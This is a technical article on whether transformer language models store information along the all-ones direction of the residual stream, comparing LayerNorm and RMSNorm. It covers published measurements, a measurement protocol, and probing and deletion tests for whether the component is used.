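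To test this, they fixed each neuron at its average activation, once letting the normalisation scale adjust and once holding it constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six of the confidence neurons, they differed substantially, and in some cases most of the effect disappeared when the scale was held constant. They found confidence neurons in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, and in LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B, which use RMSNorm. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 models with LayerNorm removed, these neurons keep their large weights but can no longer act through the normalisation scale.

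An RMSNorm model could use the all-ones direction to change the normalization scale if its output layer barely read that direction. GPT-2 cannot, because LayerNorm removes the component along that direction before computing the scale.

### Why all-ones is an ordinary direction under RMSNorm

Gain aside, rotating RMSNorm's input simply rotates its output, because a rotation Q does not change lengths:

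RMSNorm(Qx) = Q RMSNorm(x).

*SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking language models, relies on this identity. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that it still holds exactly with the constant ε and a gain that is the same for all entries. A gain that varies between entries breaks the identity, but first multiplying the gain into the weights that follow, as *QuaRot* (2024) does, avoids this.

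One can then rotate everything the model writes to the stream and undo the rotation wherever the model reads from it, without changing any prediction. Because a rotation can take the all-ones direction to any other direction, nothing in the architecture sets it apart. This argument fails with LayerNorm because centring "distinguishes the all-ones direction", as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) puts it.

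#### The privileged-basis experiments

In trained transformers, a few coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other, although by the same reasoning no individual coordinate should be special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), of the AI company Anthropic, looked for the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In their 200-million-parameter model, which had a hidden size of 1,280, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with outliers.

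They first suspected LayerNorm, which depends on the coordinates. When they replaced it with RMSNorm and a single shared gain, the model performed just as well. The outliers remained and were if anything more extreme, so centring was not the cause.

The team next considered rounding errors as a possible explanation. Rotating the trained RMSNorm model barely changed its loss. The team also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks, and these learned as well as the original. When all blocks shared one rotation, the outliers disappeared from the stream but reappeared in the coordinates the blocks computed in. When every read and write used a different rotation, the outliers nearly vanished.

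That left Adam as the most likely cause, because it rescales each weight's update separately and so depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. The team said they had not proved this.

Later work strengthens the case. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found fewer outliers when Adam's rescaling was weakened or when the optimiser worked in rotated coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space. This does not contradict the Anthropic result, because rotating the parameters that Adam updates differs from rotating the activations between blocks.

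*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) compared transformers that initially computed the same function but had differently rotated query and key weights. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

#### Sign flips and the all-ones direction

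Even if Adam makes coordinates special, there is a good argument that it does not make the all-ones direction special, although that direction is defined by the coordinates. Singh points out that Adam is still symmetric under reordering coordinates and flipping their signs. The conclusion about the all-ones direction is derived from these symmetries.

Flipping the sign of one residual stream coordinate throughout an RMSNorm model, in the embeddings and in all reading and writing weights, leaves its predictions unchanged, even if the gain varies across coordinates. If Adam trains the original and flipped versions on the same data, they differ only by this flip at every step. If initial weights are as likely to be positive as negative, the two starting points are equally likely.

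The same holds for flipping any set of coordinates. So for a given token and layer, once the sizes of the entries are known, every combination of signs is equally likely across random initialisations. This is also true of the coin tosses in the chance calculation, so the same bound on large cosines applies to the trained model.

In such a model, the all-ones direction (1, 1, 1, ..., 1) is no more special than (1, −1, 1, ..., −1) or any other pattern of signs. Any drift in a down-projection would be as likely to push a given output up as down. The model can still store information along all-ones, but we have no reason to expect it to store more there than along the other patterns.

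In an RMSNorm model, a component along the all-ones direction clearly above chance would then suggest that something treats positive and negative entries differently. Initial weights with a non-zero average would do this. So would fixed position vectors added to the stream, because their signs do not flip with those of the weights. The argument does not cover LayerNorm models, because flipping the signs of some entries changes the mean that centring subtracts.

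### Post-norm models and readers that bypass LayerNorm

The proof for LayerNorm models depends on where the normalisation is placed. In a post-norm model, the next block reads LayerNorm's output directly, so it can read any mean that the gain and bias add.

In post-norm models, LayerNorm's gain and bias can give the stream a nonzero mean, which lasts for one block until the next LayerNorm removes it. Jiang and colleagues had to allow for this when they converted post-norm models. They centre the copy of the stream that skips the block, but the block still reads the uncentred vector. Anything the block writes along all-ones is removed immediately by the next LayerNorm. Shirodkar and Narayanan's result about LayerNorm outputs implies that the stream cannot vary along 1/g, the elementwise reciprocal of the gain.

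Models such as OLMo 2 normalise each block's output before adding it to the stream, but their blocks read the stream without normalising it, so the all-ones component reaches the reading weights at full size. Using LayerNorm on the outputs would not prevent this, because it would centre each block's output rather than the stream the next block reads, and its gain and bias could reintroduce a mean.

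Even in a pre-norm LayerNorm model, the list of readers can be longer than the standard diagram suggests. Each of these additions could read the component:

- a long skip connection that carries an early layer's stream to a later layer without normalising it
- an extra output head attached to a middle layer
- a second model that takes the raw hidden vectors as its input, such as an image generator that uses a language model to encode its prompts
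- in models with several parallel streams, the part that computes how to mix them, if it reads them without centring.

A component can sometimes read the all-ones direction even when its input passes through a LayerNorm. If the model concatenates the residual stream with another vector and normalises the two together, LayerNorm subtracts their joint mean. The difference between their separate means remains in the output, where the component can read it.

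Such a reader is easy to overlook, so it helps to test the list on the running model by adding a different moderate constant to each token's stream at an early layer and comparing the predictions with the originals. If every reader centres first, the two sets of predictions will agree up to rounding error. A larger difference means that the list is missing a reader, and repeating the test at later layers helps to locate it.

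## Measuring the all-ones component in trained models

Most direct measurements of the all-ones component in large language models come from one group at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Re-Introducing LayerNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) measured seven existing models and listed the angles in a table. In the 2026 version, Gupta and colleagues plotted the same models layer by layer and added eight models they had trained themselves.

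Most of the models' average components along the all-ones direction look consistent with chance. The exceptions are GPT-2 XL, whose vectors have a clear negative component, and two Llama models, whose vectors vary along the direction much less than random vectors would.

### Seven models and a million tokens

The group ran one million tokens from Wikipedia articles through each model. They recorded every token's vector before and after each normalisation layer and computed its angle with the all-ones direction. The table gives the average angles in degrees, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

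| Model | Hidden size d | Normalisation | Before normalisation | After the attention block's norm | After the MLP block's norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | LayerNorm | 101.48 ± 3.20 | 89.95 ± 1.30 | 89.63 ± 1.30 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 2,048 | LayerNorm | 89.63 ± 1.84 | 88.85 ± 1.82 | 89.47 ± 1.84 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | LayerNorm | 89.88 ± 1.84 | 88.74 ± 1.81 | 89.39 ± 1.83 |
| GPT-J 6B | 4,096 | LayerNorm | 88.74 ± 1.68 | 89.59 ± 1.69 | – |
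| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | LayerNorm | 89.27 ± 1.58 | 89.02 ± 1.57 | 88.97 ± 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | RMSNorm | 89.47 ± 0.15 | 89.48 ± 0.14 | 89.72 ± 0.15 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | RMSNorm | 90.01 ± 0.15 | 90.15 ± 0.15 | 89.97 ± 0.15 |

GPT-J has only one normalisation layer per block, so its last cell is empty.

The last two columns describe vectors after the gain and bias are applied. The recorded lengths confirm this, since GPT-2 XL's vectors have an average length of 21.4 after the attention block's LayerNorm, while centring and rescaling alone would give exactly √1600 = 40. For the LayerNorm models, these columns therefore show only what the gain and bias add along the all-ones direction. Only the "before normalisation" column describes the residual stream.

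Across both kinds of model, only GPT-2 XL showed an all-ones component before normalisation large enough that Gupta and colleagues would accept it as a reason for centring.

### The averages compared with chance

Dividing the cosine of each average angle by the chance level, 1/√d, makes the models comparable. Raw angles are a poor scale because 101° looks close to 90°. The last column divides each model's standard deviation by 57.3°/√d, the standard deviation expected for random vectors.

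| Model | Cosine of the average angle | In chance standard deviations | Spread relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | −0.199 | −8.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.006 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.002 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.022 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.013 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.009 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.0002 | 0.0 | 0.17 |

Six of the seven averages lie within 1.5 standard deviations of zero, using the spread expected for random directions. GPT-J's is the largest of the six, and about one random direction in six would give a larger average. On these six averages, the all-ones direction behaves like a random direction.

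### GPT-2 XL

In GPT-2 XL, the average cosine between residual stream vectors and the all-ones direction is eight standard deviations from zero, using the standard deviation for random directions. By the bound on large cosines, a random direction has a probability below one in 20 trillion of being this far from zero. About 4% of the vectors' squared length lies along the all-ones direction, compared with 0.06% by chance. The vectors have an average length of 237, so a typical entry has a magnitude of about 5.9, and the entries average roughly −1.2.

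This is far from what chance would produce, but small next to the rest of the vector, because removing 4% of the squared length shortens a vector by only 2%. The all-ones component also has no effect on the model's predictions, because GPT-2 XL applies LayerNorm before every read from the residual stream.

Gupta and colleagues note the exception in both versions but do not explain it. The architecture alone is unlikely to be the cause, because in their own training runs, described below, GPT-2 models of up to one billion parameters stayed at 90° on average. The remaining possible causes are GPT-2 XL's greater size, its data and the details of its training. Adam, dropout and tied embeddings can each move the component in a LayerNorm model even though no block reads it. The training runs used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the optimiser alone was not enough to produce such an offset at those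 sizes.

The published weights would allow a more direct answer. Per-vector means add up from block to block, so anyone can run text through GPT-2 XL and measure how much each block contributes to the −1.2. If a few blocks contribute most of it, their column sums and output biases would show how. A small contribution from every block would instead suggest a cause that acts throughout the model, such as the optimiser.

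### Why a million tokens are not a million draws

GPT-Neo's average angle to the all-ones direction differs from 90° by 0.37°. The standard deviation is 1.84° over a million tokens, so the difference is about 200 standard errors, but it is only 0.3 times the standard deviation expected for random directions.

The two figures differ because a million token vectors that share a direction provide little more information than one independent sample. In many models, the vectors of unrelated tokens point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. Each vector is then the sum of a large common part and a smaller part that depends on the token and its context.

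*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the vectors of each token type (each distinct entry in the model's vocabulary), then averages those averages to find their centre, which is the part they have in common. The centre's length grows with depth, from 35 to 379 in GPT-2 and from 25 to 424 in Gemma 2. In GPT-2's early and middle layers, the average vector for a token type typically differs from the centre by about 0.8 times the centre's length. If these differences are roughly at right angles to the centre, the common part makes up 1/(1 + 0.8²), or about 61%, of the squared length. In the last layer the difference falls to 0.3 times the centre's length, which gives about 92%. Individual tokens vary more than the averages of token types, so the common part makes up a smaller share of a single token's vector.

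GPT-2 XL's token vectors also have a common part. In a test on ten sequences, the essay *understanding counterbalancing subtractions* found that the average cosine between these vectors starts small and rises sharply after the first layer, so most of the common part does not come from the embeddings. If GPT-2 XL's all-ones offset belongs to the common part, the first layer would be the first place to look for the offset's source.

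In other models, token vectors have much less in common. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that in its RMSNorm models the vectors of different tokens stayed nearly orthogonal throughout training, regardless of the optimiser.

This matters for the chance level. If a fraction s of the squared length is common to all tokens and the rest varies independently, the average cosine over very many tokens has a chance standard deviation of

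√s / √d.

When s is near 1, this is the familiar 1/√d, and when s = 0.61, it is 22% smaller. If tokens were orthogonal on average, s would be near zero, and even an average cosine well below 1/√d could be unusual. Using 1/√d for every model can therefore hide a real offset, though it will not create a false one. Measuring the average cosine along many random directions gives the right scale without an estimate of s.

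### Llama's narrow spread

Both Llama models have a standard deviation of 0.15°, about a sixth of the 0.90° expected for independent random vectors of the same dimension. This difference is hard to interpret because Gupta and colleagues do not specify whether they calculated the ± figures by pooling all layers or by averaging the spread within each one.

They seem to have averaged within layers, because their table of vector lengths gives GPT-2 XL's as 237 ± 37, a spread of 16%. Residual stream vectors usually grow with depth, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites work by Heimersheim and Turner that found exponential growth in several models. If lengths only doubled from the first layer to the last, pooling the layers would give a spread of about 20%, even with no variation between tokens. So ±0.15° is probably how much tokens differ within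 a typical Llama layer.

The 2024 version attributes the wider spread of the LayerNorm models to a long tail of unusual tokens, which its plots leave out. A few such tokens are enough to produce a wide spread. If one token in 512 has an angle 40° away from the rest, it produces a spread of 1.8° by itself. But a long tail in the LayerNorm models doesn't explain why Llama's spread falls so far below chance.

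A large common part would narrow the spread because it contributes the same amount to every token's cosine. Only the remaining fraction 1 − s varies, so the spread is multiplied by √(1 − s). For the spread to shrink to a sixth, s must be about 97%, more than the 92% estimated above for token types in GPT-2's last layer. The average cosine between two tokens in the same Llama layer would then have to be about 0.97, which is easy to check.

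Variation concentrated along a few lines could also produce this narrow spread, if the all-ones direction happened to be nearly perpendicular to them. If all the variation lay along a single line, the spread would be this narrow along about 13% of random directions. With three equally strong lines, the figure would be below 1%. The same narrow spread appears in two separate models, which makes such a coincidence less likely.

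The remaining explanation is that training specifically reduced variation along the all-ones direction. This conflicts with the sign-flip argument, under which there is no reason for an RMSNorm model to treat (1, 1, ..., 1) differently from (1, −1, ..., 1) or any other pattern of signs.

The spread along random directions can help distinguish these explanations. A large common part narrows the spread along nearly every direction, while under the last explanation the spread narrows only along all-ones. The 2026 version plots two random directions for both Llama models but doesn't tabulate their spreads.

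The spreads may also be unreliable in general. In the four LayerNorm models other than GPT-2 XL, the standard deviation is almost the same before and after normalisation, such as 1.84°, 1.82° and 1.84° in GPT-Neo and 1.58°, 1.57° and 1.57° in Pythia-6.9B. Such a match is unsurprising for Llama, because RMSNorm with fairly even gains barely changes a vector's direction. But LayerNorm removes the all-ones component completely, and the gain and bias then create a new one, so nothing in the process makes the two spreads agree to within 2%. The agreement may come from the way the group computed the standard deviations, so Llama's factor of six needs an independent measurement before anyone relies on it.

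### Models measured during training

Measurements of finished models don't show whether their vectors were always at nearly 90° to the all-ones direction or became so during training. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2 architectures of four sizes on OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data. They trained each size once with LayerNorm and once with RMSNorm, keeping everything else the same.

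| Parameters | Layers | Hidden size d | Initial learning rate | Training steps | Chance spread of angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 2.53° |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 0.0006 | 100,000 | 2.07° |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 0.0003 | 50,000 | 1.79° |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 0.0003 | 50,000 | 1.27° |

They saved the models every 1,000 steps up to step 10,000 and every 10,000 steps after that, and ran the same million Wikipedia tokens through each checkpoint. In the 1B models, the average angle to the all-ones vector was 90° at every checkpoint with either kind of normalisation. The average angles to two random vectors were also 90° throughout.

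The paired models differ only in their normalisation, so this is better evidence than a comparison of Pythia with Llama, which differ in many other ways. It shows that centring is not the reason the residual stream stays near 90° to the all-ones direction. The result is also expected from the architecture. An untrained model starts at the chance level, as the analysis by Francazi and colleagues implies, and neither kind of normalisation pushes the model towards the all-ones direction during training.

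The runs were short, with at most 3.3 billion tokens each (50,000 steps with a batch size of 64 and sequences of up to 1,024 tokens), if the batch size counts all the sequences in a step. A slow drift, like the one Adam can cause in a LayerNorm model, might take longer to appear. The first checkpoint, at 1,000 steps, is also too late to show the earliest part of training, when negative weight drift is fastest.

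One of the two random controls has the same length as the all-ones vector and the other does not, but a vector's length does not affect its angle with other vectors, so the controls are just two random draws. Even if the all-ones direction were ordinary, it would be the most extreme of the three directions in a third of experiments. Two controls can reveal a departure as large as GPT-2 XL's, but not one only two or three times the standard deviation expected by chance.

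### Measurements in other networks and newer models

Zhang and Sennrich measured per-vector means in a recurrent translation network when they introduced RMSNorm in 2019. Without normalisation, both the mean and the standard deviation of the network's hidden vectors were unstable. RMSNorm stabilised the standard deviation, and the mean also became more stable, although RMSNorm does not control it. They then started training from weights centred on 0.2 instead of 0, which favours outputs with a non-zero mean. LayerNorm and RMSNorm both did worse than with ordinary initial weights, but LayerNorm became very unstable despite centring its inputs, while RMSNorm was more stable.

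Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, found a benefit from centring in small networks. They trained MLPs of different depths to classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and found that the mean and length of the layer inputs varied much more during training with RMSNorm than with LayerNorm. In these MLPs, however, an activation function comes between each normalisation layer and the next linear layer. A one-sided activation such as ReLU produces a large mean by itself, so the result does not directly apply to a transformer's residual stream.

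For newer language models, the closest evidence comes from Shirodkar and Narayanan. They did not measure the angle between the stream and all-ones, but one of their measurements is equivalent to it. RMSNorm turns each entry x_i into g_i x_i / RMS(x). Dividing each output entry by its gain and adding up the results gives

Σ x_i / RMS(x) = dμ / RMS(x) = d × cosine.

The component of an RMSNorm layer's output along the direction 1/g is proportional to the cosine between the residual stream and the all-ones direction. Shirodkar and Narayanan measured the average square of this component at the inputs of attention blocks in six trained models (Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B, two sizes of Gemma 3 and Gemma-4-E4B). In these models, the average square along the weakest direction was at most 1.2% of that along 1/g.

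These models therefore do not leave the all-ones direction empty. But the comparison doesn't show that they use it more than other directions, because the weakest direction of a trained model is far weaker than a typical one. Comparing the all-ones direction with random directions in the same recorded data would settle that.

### What averages conceal

Deviations from 90° in different layers can cancel when the angle is averaged. Suppose a model with d = 4096 had an angle of 85° in half its layers and 95° in the other half. The cosine in each layer would be more than five chance standard deviations from zero, with 0.76% of the squared length along all-ones, yet the overall average would be exactly 90°. Llama-3's average of 90.01° is compatible with anything from this pattern to a cosine near zero in every layer. The layer-by-layer plots in the 2026 version are more informative on this point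 than the 2024 table.

Positive and negative cosines can also cancel in an average over tokens. Consider two imaginary models in which the all-ones direction accounts for 1% of each token's squared norm. In the first, every token has a cosine of 0.1 with all-ones. The average is large, but the all-ones component is the same for every token, so it can't be used to distinguish them. In the second, nouns have a cosine of 0.1 and all other tokens have −0.1. If half the tokens are nouns, the average angle is exactly 90°, even though the sign of the all-ones component identifies every noun.

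The two parts add up to the average share:

average share = (average cosine)² + (standard deviation of the cosine)².

The average cosine measures the offset, and the standard deviation measures the variation between tokens. In GPT-J, the offset contributes about 0.05% and the variation about 0.09%, if the published standard deviation is reliable. The total is more than five times the chance share of 0.024%, although the offset alone is unremarkable. Checking only whether the average angle is close to 90° would miss most of that component.

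### A measurement protocol

These problems are avoidable at little extra cost. A sound measurement of a single model could go as follows.

1. Record the residual stream itself, just before every normalisation layer, including the final one. Load the weights unaltered, because some analysis libraries, TransformerLens among them, can centre the writing weights on loading and so delete the component before the measurement starts. Run the same code on an untrained copy of the model, which should show cosines at about the chance level.

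2. Treat the first token of each sequence separately. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* found that in GPT-2 models its vector is nearly ten times as long as the others, with the largest jump, from about 500 to 3,600, coming from an attention head in layer 3. In a sequence of 512 tokens, a vector ten times as long as the rest accounts for 16% of the total squared length. Other extreme tokens need the same treatment: the longest Llama-2 vector that Gupta and colleagues recorded was 74 times the average length.

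3. For each layer, compute the cosine of every remaining token with the all-ones direction, keeping the sign. Report the average and the standard deviation separately, along with a few percentiles, because a handful of unusual tokens can dominate the standard deviation.

4. Repeat step 3 for several hundred random directions, and find where the all-ones direction ranks among them on offset and on variation. The offset should be ranked by its magnitude, while the variation can be unusual by being either too large or too small.

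5. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole documents instead of tokens, since tokens in one document resemble each other. Then repeat the measurement on a different kind of text, such as code.

The random directions in step 4 should have entries drawn from a distribution centred on zero, such as a normal distribution. Entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 produce vectors with a cosine of about 0.87 with all-ones, so the controls would point mostly along the direction being tested.

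Vectors whose entries are randomly +1 or −1 are worth adding as a second set of controls. Like the all-ones vector, they give every coordinate the same absolute weight, so a few outlier coordinates affect them to the same degree. Normally distributed directions weight coordinates differently, and one may look extreme only because it gives an outlier a large weight. If the all-ones vector stands out among random sign vectors, the explanation must involve the signs of the entries, which the per-vector mean depends on.

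The protocol needs to store only a running sum of the cosines and of their squares for each direction and layer, plus the individual all-ones cosines for the percentiles, so the vectors themselves can be discarded. For a thousand random directions, this adds a few per cent to the arithmetic Llama-3-8B already performs. Gupta and colleagues saved all their vectors, which took 2 terabytes for GPT-2 XL and about 4 for Llama-3-8B, and they give this as the reason for not testing larger models.

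When compared with 999 random directions, an ordinary direction ranks first on a given measure in one layer out of a thousand, on average. A 32-layer model has many chances to produce such a result, so a single extreme layer is weak evidence. A long run of extreme layers is weaker evidence than the same number of independent results, because each layer's stream contains everything that earlier layers wrote. The best check is to repeat the measurement on models trained from different random seeds, since an accidental offset would vary in size and sign between seeds.

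## Testing whether the component carries information

A model can store something along the all-ones direction even if the component there is no larger than expected by chance. The residual stream holds many features at once, so each accounts for only a little of the vector's length. If a vector is the sum of 50 equally strong, orthogonal features, its cosine with each is 1/√50, or about 0.14, and its cosine with a feature that the token lacks is near zero. A feature that appears in one token in a thousand therefore has an average cosine close to zero, even if the model relies on it heavily.

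A component with a much smaller cosine can also be large enough to read. Before applying its gain, RMSNorm scales every vector to length √d, so the component along any direction is √d times the cosine. For a chance-level cosine of 1/√d, the component is 1, the typical size of a single entry in the normalised vector. A block can use such a component if it varies reliably with the input and some of the block's weights respond to it.

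A large component carries no information if it is the same for every token, although the model might still depend on it as a constant, much as it depends on a bias.

### Varying, decodable and used

"The model stores information along this direction" can mean any of three things:

- The component varies, meaning that it differs from token to token.
- It is decodable, meaning that an observer can predict some property of the text or of the model's output from it.
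- The model uses it, meaning that the predictions would change if the variation were gone.

A component must vary for a probe to decode information from it or for it to inform the model's predictions, but the model may not use the information a probe can decode. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads. Elazar and colleagues tested this in 2021 by deleting decodable information from a model and measuring how much its performance dropped. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises the result as showing that how well a probe decodes a property need not correlate with how much the model's task depends on it.

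Each claim needs its own test, and the architecture already settles some of the outcomes.

| Claim | Test | Pre-norm model with LayerNorm | Pre-norm model with RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies | Compare its variance with that along random directions | Either outcome possible | Either outcome possible |
| Decodable | Train a probe on the per-vector mean, and the same probe on random directions | Either outcome possible | Either outcome possible |
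| Used | Subtract the mean wherever the model reads the stream, and compare the rise in loss with that from deleting random directions | No change, apart from rounding | Either outcome possible |

The "no change" entry follows from the invariance proof, provided that every component that reads the residual stream subtracts the mean first. It holds even if a probe can decode something perfectly from the mean.

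### Testing for variation

The measurement protocol already covers most of the first test. It ranks the all-ones direction among several hundred random directions by the standard deviation of the cosine.

The cosine with the all-ones direction is a better measure than the raw per-vector mean, which also depends on the vector's length. Suppose every token's vector had a cosine of 0.02, but the first token's vector were ten times as long as the others. Its mean would also be ten times as large, so the mean would appear to mark the start of the text. But RMSNorm divides by the length, so the blocks would receive the same component for every token.

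The component almost certainly varies, since nothing in training forces it to be exactly constant, so the more useful result is how its variance ranks against the variance along other directions. Unusually high variance suggests that some part of the model writes to the direction, either as a function it learned or as a side effect, while unusually low variance limits how strong a signal along the direction can be. An ordinary rank leaves the question open, because directions that carry features can have ordinary variance.

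### Probing the per-vector mean

A probe is a simple model trained to predict some property from activations. Here it gets a single number per token, the cosine with all-ones. Three properties are worth trying first:

- the token's position in the text, which fixed position vectors could write into the mean
- the token's frequency in ordinary text, which tied embeddings could put there
- next-token entropy, a measure of how unsure the model is about the next token, which a model could control through the normalisation scale.

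With one input, the probe can be very simple. It sorts the tokens by cosine into 50 equal groups and predicts the average value of the property in each group. Its score is the fraction of the property's variance that these predictions explain in documents not used for fitting. Unlike a straight line, this probe also detects cases where large positive and large negative cosines correspond to the same value of the property. A simple probe is also preferable to a more elaborate one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a complex probe may compute the property itself or exploit noise, so its success is weak evidence about what the activations contain.

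The survey also describes a control introduced by Hewitt and Liang. Researchers train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. The difference, called selectivity, is low if the probe succeeds by memorising. A probe with 50 groups and a million tokens can memorise very little, so here the control is mainly useful for finding bugs in the code.

Random directions are the more important control, because a probe can partly predict a property like frequency from almost any direction. The word "the" makes up several per cent of English text, and its embedding has some cosine with all-ones by chance. A probe can learn that cosines near this value go with a very common token, which is enough to score above zero. Testing on new documents doesn't help, because they contain "the" as well. Comparing with random directions accounts for this effect, because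 it occurs along them too. One can also exclude some token types entirely when fitting the probe.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) shows how uninformative a probe can be without such a comparison. In Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, a probe given the whole vector distinguished two tasks with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers because the tasks use different words. Interventions, however, suggested that layer 5 was the one that mattered. A probe restricted to one direction and scored against 22 random directions narrowed the range to layers 0 to 15 but could not single out layer 5. In another model, BAGEL, the one-direction probe succeeded in particular layers, but intervening on the direction had no effect.

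Twenty-two random directions would be too few to compare with the all-ones direction. Testing three properties in each of 32 layers takes 96 tests, and an ordinary direction would rank first in about four of them by chance.

### Deleting the component

To delete the component along a unit vector u, one subtracts it:

x ← x − (x · u) u

This is the projection that Elazar and colleagues' method, amnesic probing, applies to a direction found by a probe. For the all-ones direction it amounts to centring. In an RMSNorm model, centring just before each normalisation layer turns RMSNorm into LayerNorm with the same gain and no bias. The whole experiment is therefore a small change to one function:

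1. Replace every RMSNorm with the version that subtracts the mean first, including the final one. Any part of the model that reads the stream without normalising it needs the same subtraction.
2. Run ordinary text through the original and the altered model, and measure the rise in loss per token.
3. Repeat this for several hundred random directions, deleting one at a time at the same places.
4. See where the all-ones direction ranks, again resampling whole documents to estimate the uncertainty.

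The component has to be deleted everywhere because later layers can write it again. For this reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) deletes a direction at all 80 layers of the model it studies. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) deletes a direction at three points in every layer (the block's input, middle and output). It also runs the unaltered model through the same code, so that the deletion is the only difference between the two runs.

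Results from a single layer can mislead. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), about 89% of the characters in Qwen 3.5-2B's output were Chinese. Deleting a direction associated with language choice barely changed this figure when done in early or middle layers, but reduced it to 18% when done at layer 24.

The normalisation scale should be recomputed after the deletion rather than kept from the original run, because the choice can change the result substantially. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* estimated the direct effects of GPT-2 Small's attention heads both ways, and the estimates differed by about 50% on average.

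#### Choosing fair controls

Deleting almost any direction changes a model's output a little. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, deleting a random direction changed the text of 42 out of 50 answers, but the number showing the behaviour under study fell only from 21 to 19. Deleting the direction fitted to that behaviour reduced the number to 9. A changed output, or even a small rise in loss, after deleting the all-ones direction is therefore no evidence that the direction is special. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own deletion tests, which had no random-direction control, and treats the results only as consistent with its hypothesis.

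Random directions can be a poor control too. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) points out that activations occupy a limited part of the space, and that a direction drawn without regard to them is nearly at right angles to that part. Pushing activations along such a direction could do unusual damage. The paper therefore adds controls drawn from directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned from the model's activations. (A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of directions.)

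Random directions, especially random patterns of +1 and −1, are the natural control for testing whether the all-ones direction is special, because it too is fixed without regard to the activations. Learned directions are the right control for testing whether the model relies on all-ones as much as on a typical feature. Deleting a direction also raises the loss more when the stream varies a lot along it. Plotting the rise in loss against the variance removed, with one point per direction, shows whether deleting all-ones does more damage than its variance would predict.

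#### When the loss rises

If deleting the component clearly raises the loss, the model depends on it, but doesn't necessarily read information from it. Deletion also removes any constant offset and changes the normalisation scale, and either change could raise the loss. Three more interventions can separate these effects.

| Intervention | What changes |
|---|---|
| Subtract the mean before RMSNorm | Offset, variation and scale |
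| Centre the reading weights | Offset and variation; the scale stays the same |
| Give every token the layer's average component, after rescaling | Variation only |
| Swap the component between tokens, after rescaling | Variation only, with wrong information instead of none |

Centring the reading weights means multiplying the gain into them and then subtracting each neuron's average weight, so the neuron no longer responds to the mean. The TransformerLens module `transformer_lens.weight_processing` has an option for this, which its documentation says to turn off for RMSNorm models. Someone who left it on would unintentionally remove the component's direct effect.

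The cleanest test for information is to replace each token's component with the average across tokens. If the loss rises as much as it does when the component is deleted entirely, the model was using the differences between tokens. If the loss hardly rises, the component mattered mainly as a constant or through its effect on the scale.

Another check is to vary how much of the component is subtracted. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a direction that indicates whether a name has already appeared in the text. Subtracting half, one, two and four times the component lowered a small model's accuracy from 31.7% to 29.7%, 29.0%, 27.0% and 23.0%, while random directions left it roughly unchanged. For the all-ones direction, subtracting twice the component is especially useful because it changes the mean from μ to −μ but leaves the vector's length, and hence RMSNorm's scale, unchanged.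 Any effect must then come from blocks that read the component directly.

#### When the loss does not rise

A model may use the component even if removing it leaves the loss unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the same information may exist elsewhere in the stream, or the model may have another way of reaching the same answer. For example, if the per-vector mean and a second direction both recorded a token's position, the model might still get the position from the second direction after the mean was removed.

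Swapping the component between tokens is a better test for such backups. A token at position 10 that receives the component of a token at position 500 then carries two conflicting records of its position. If the model uses the mean at all, its predictions should shift towards those for position 500, and by more than they do after swaps along random directions.

Deletion alone may be enough to decide whether to remove the direction, because a model that performs equally well without the component does not need it.

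### An invented example

This example, with invented numbers, shows that a component can pass every check on its angle and still carry information. It uses an RMSNorm model with d = 4096 and a collection of fiction in which half the tokens are inside quotation marks. After rescaling but before the gain, the all-ones component is 0.8 for tokens inside quotation marks and −0.8 for the others, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.6.

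The average component is 0, so the average cosine is 0 and the average angle is 90°. The variances add up to 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so the standard deviation is 1/64 for the cosine and 0.90° for the angle. Both match those of a random direction exactly, as does the average share of 0.024%.

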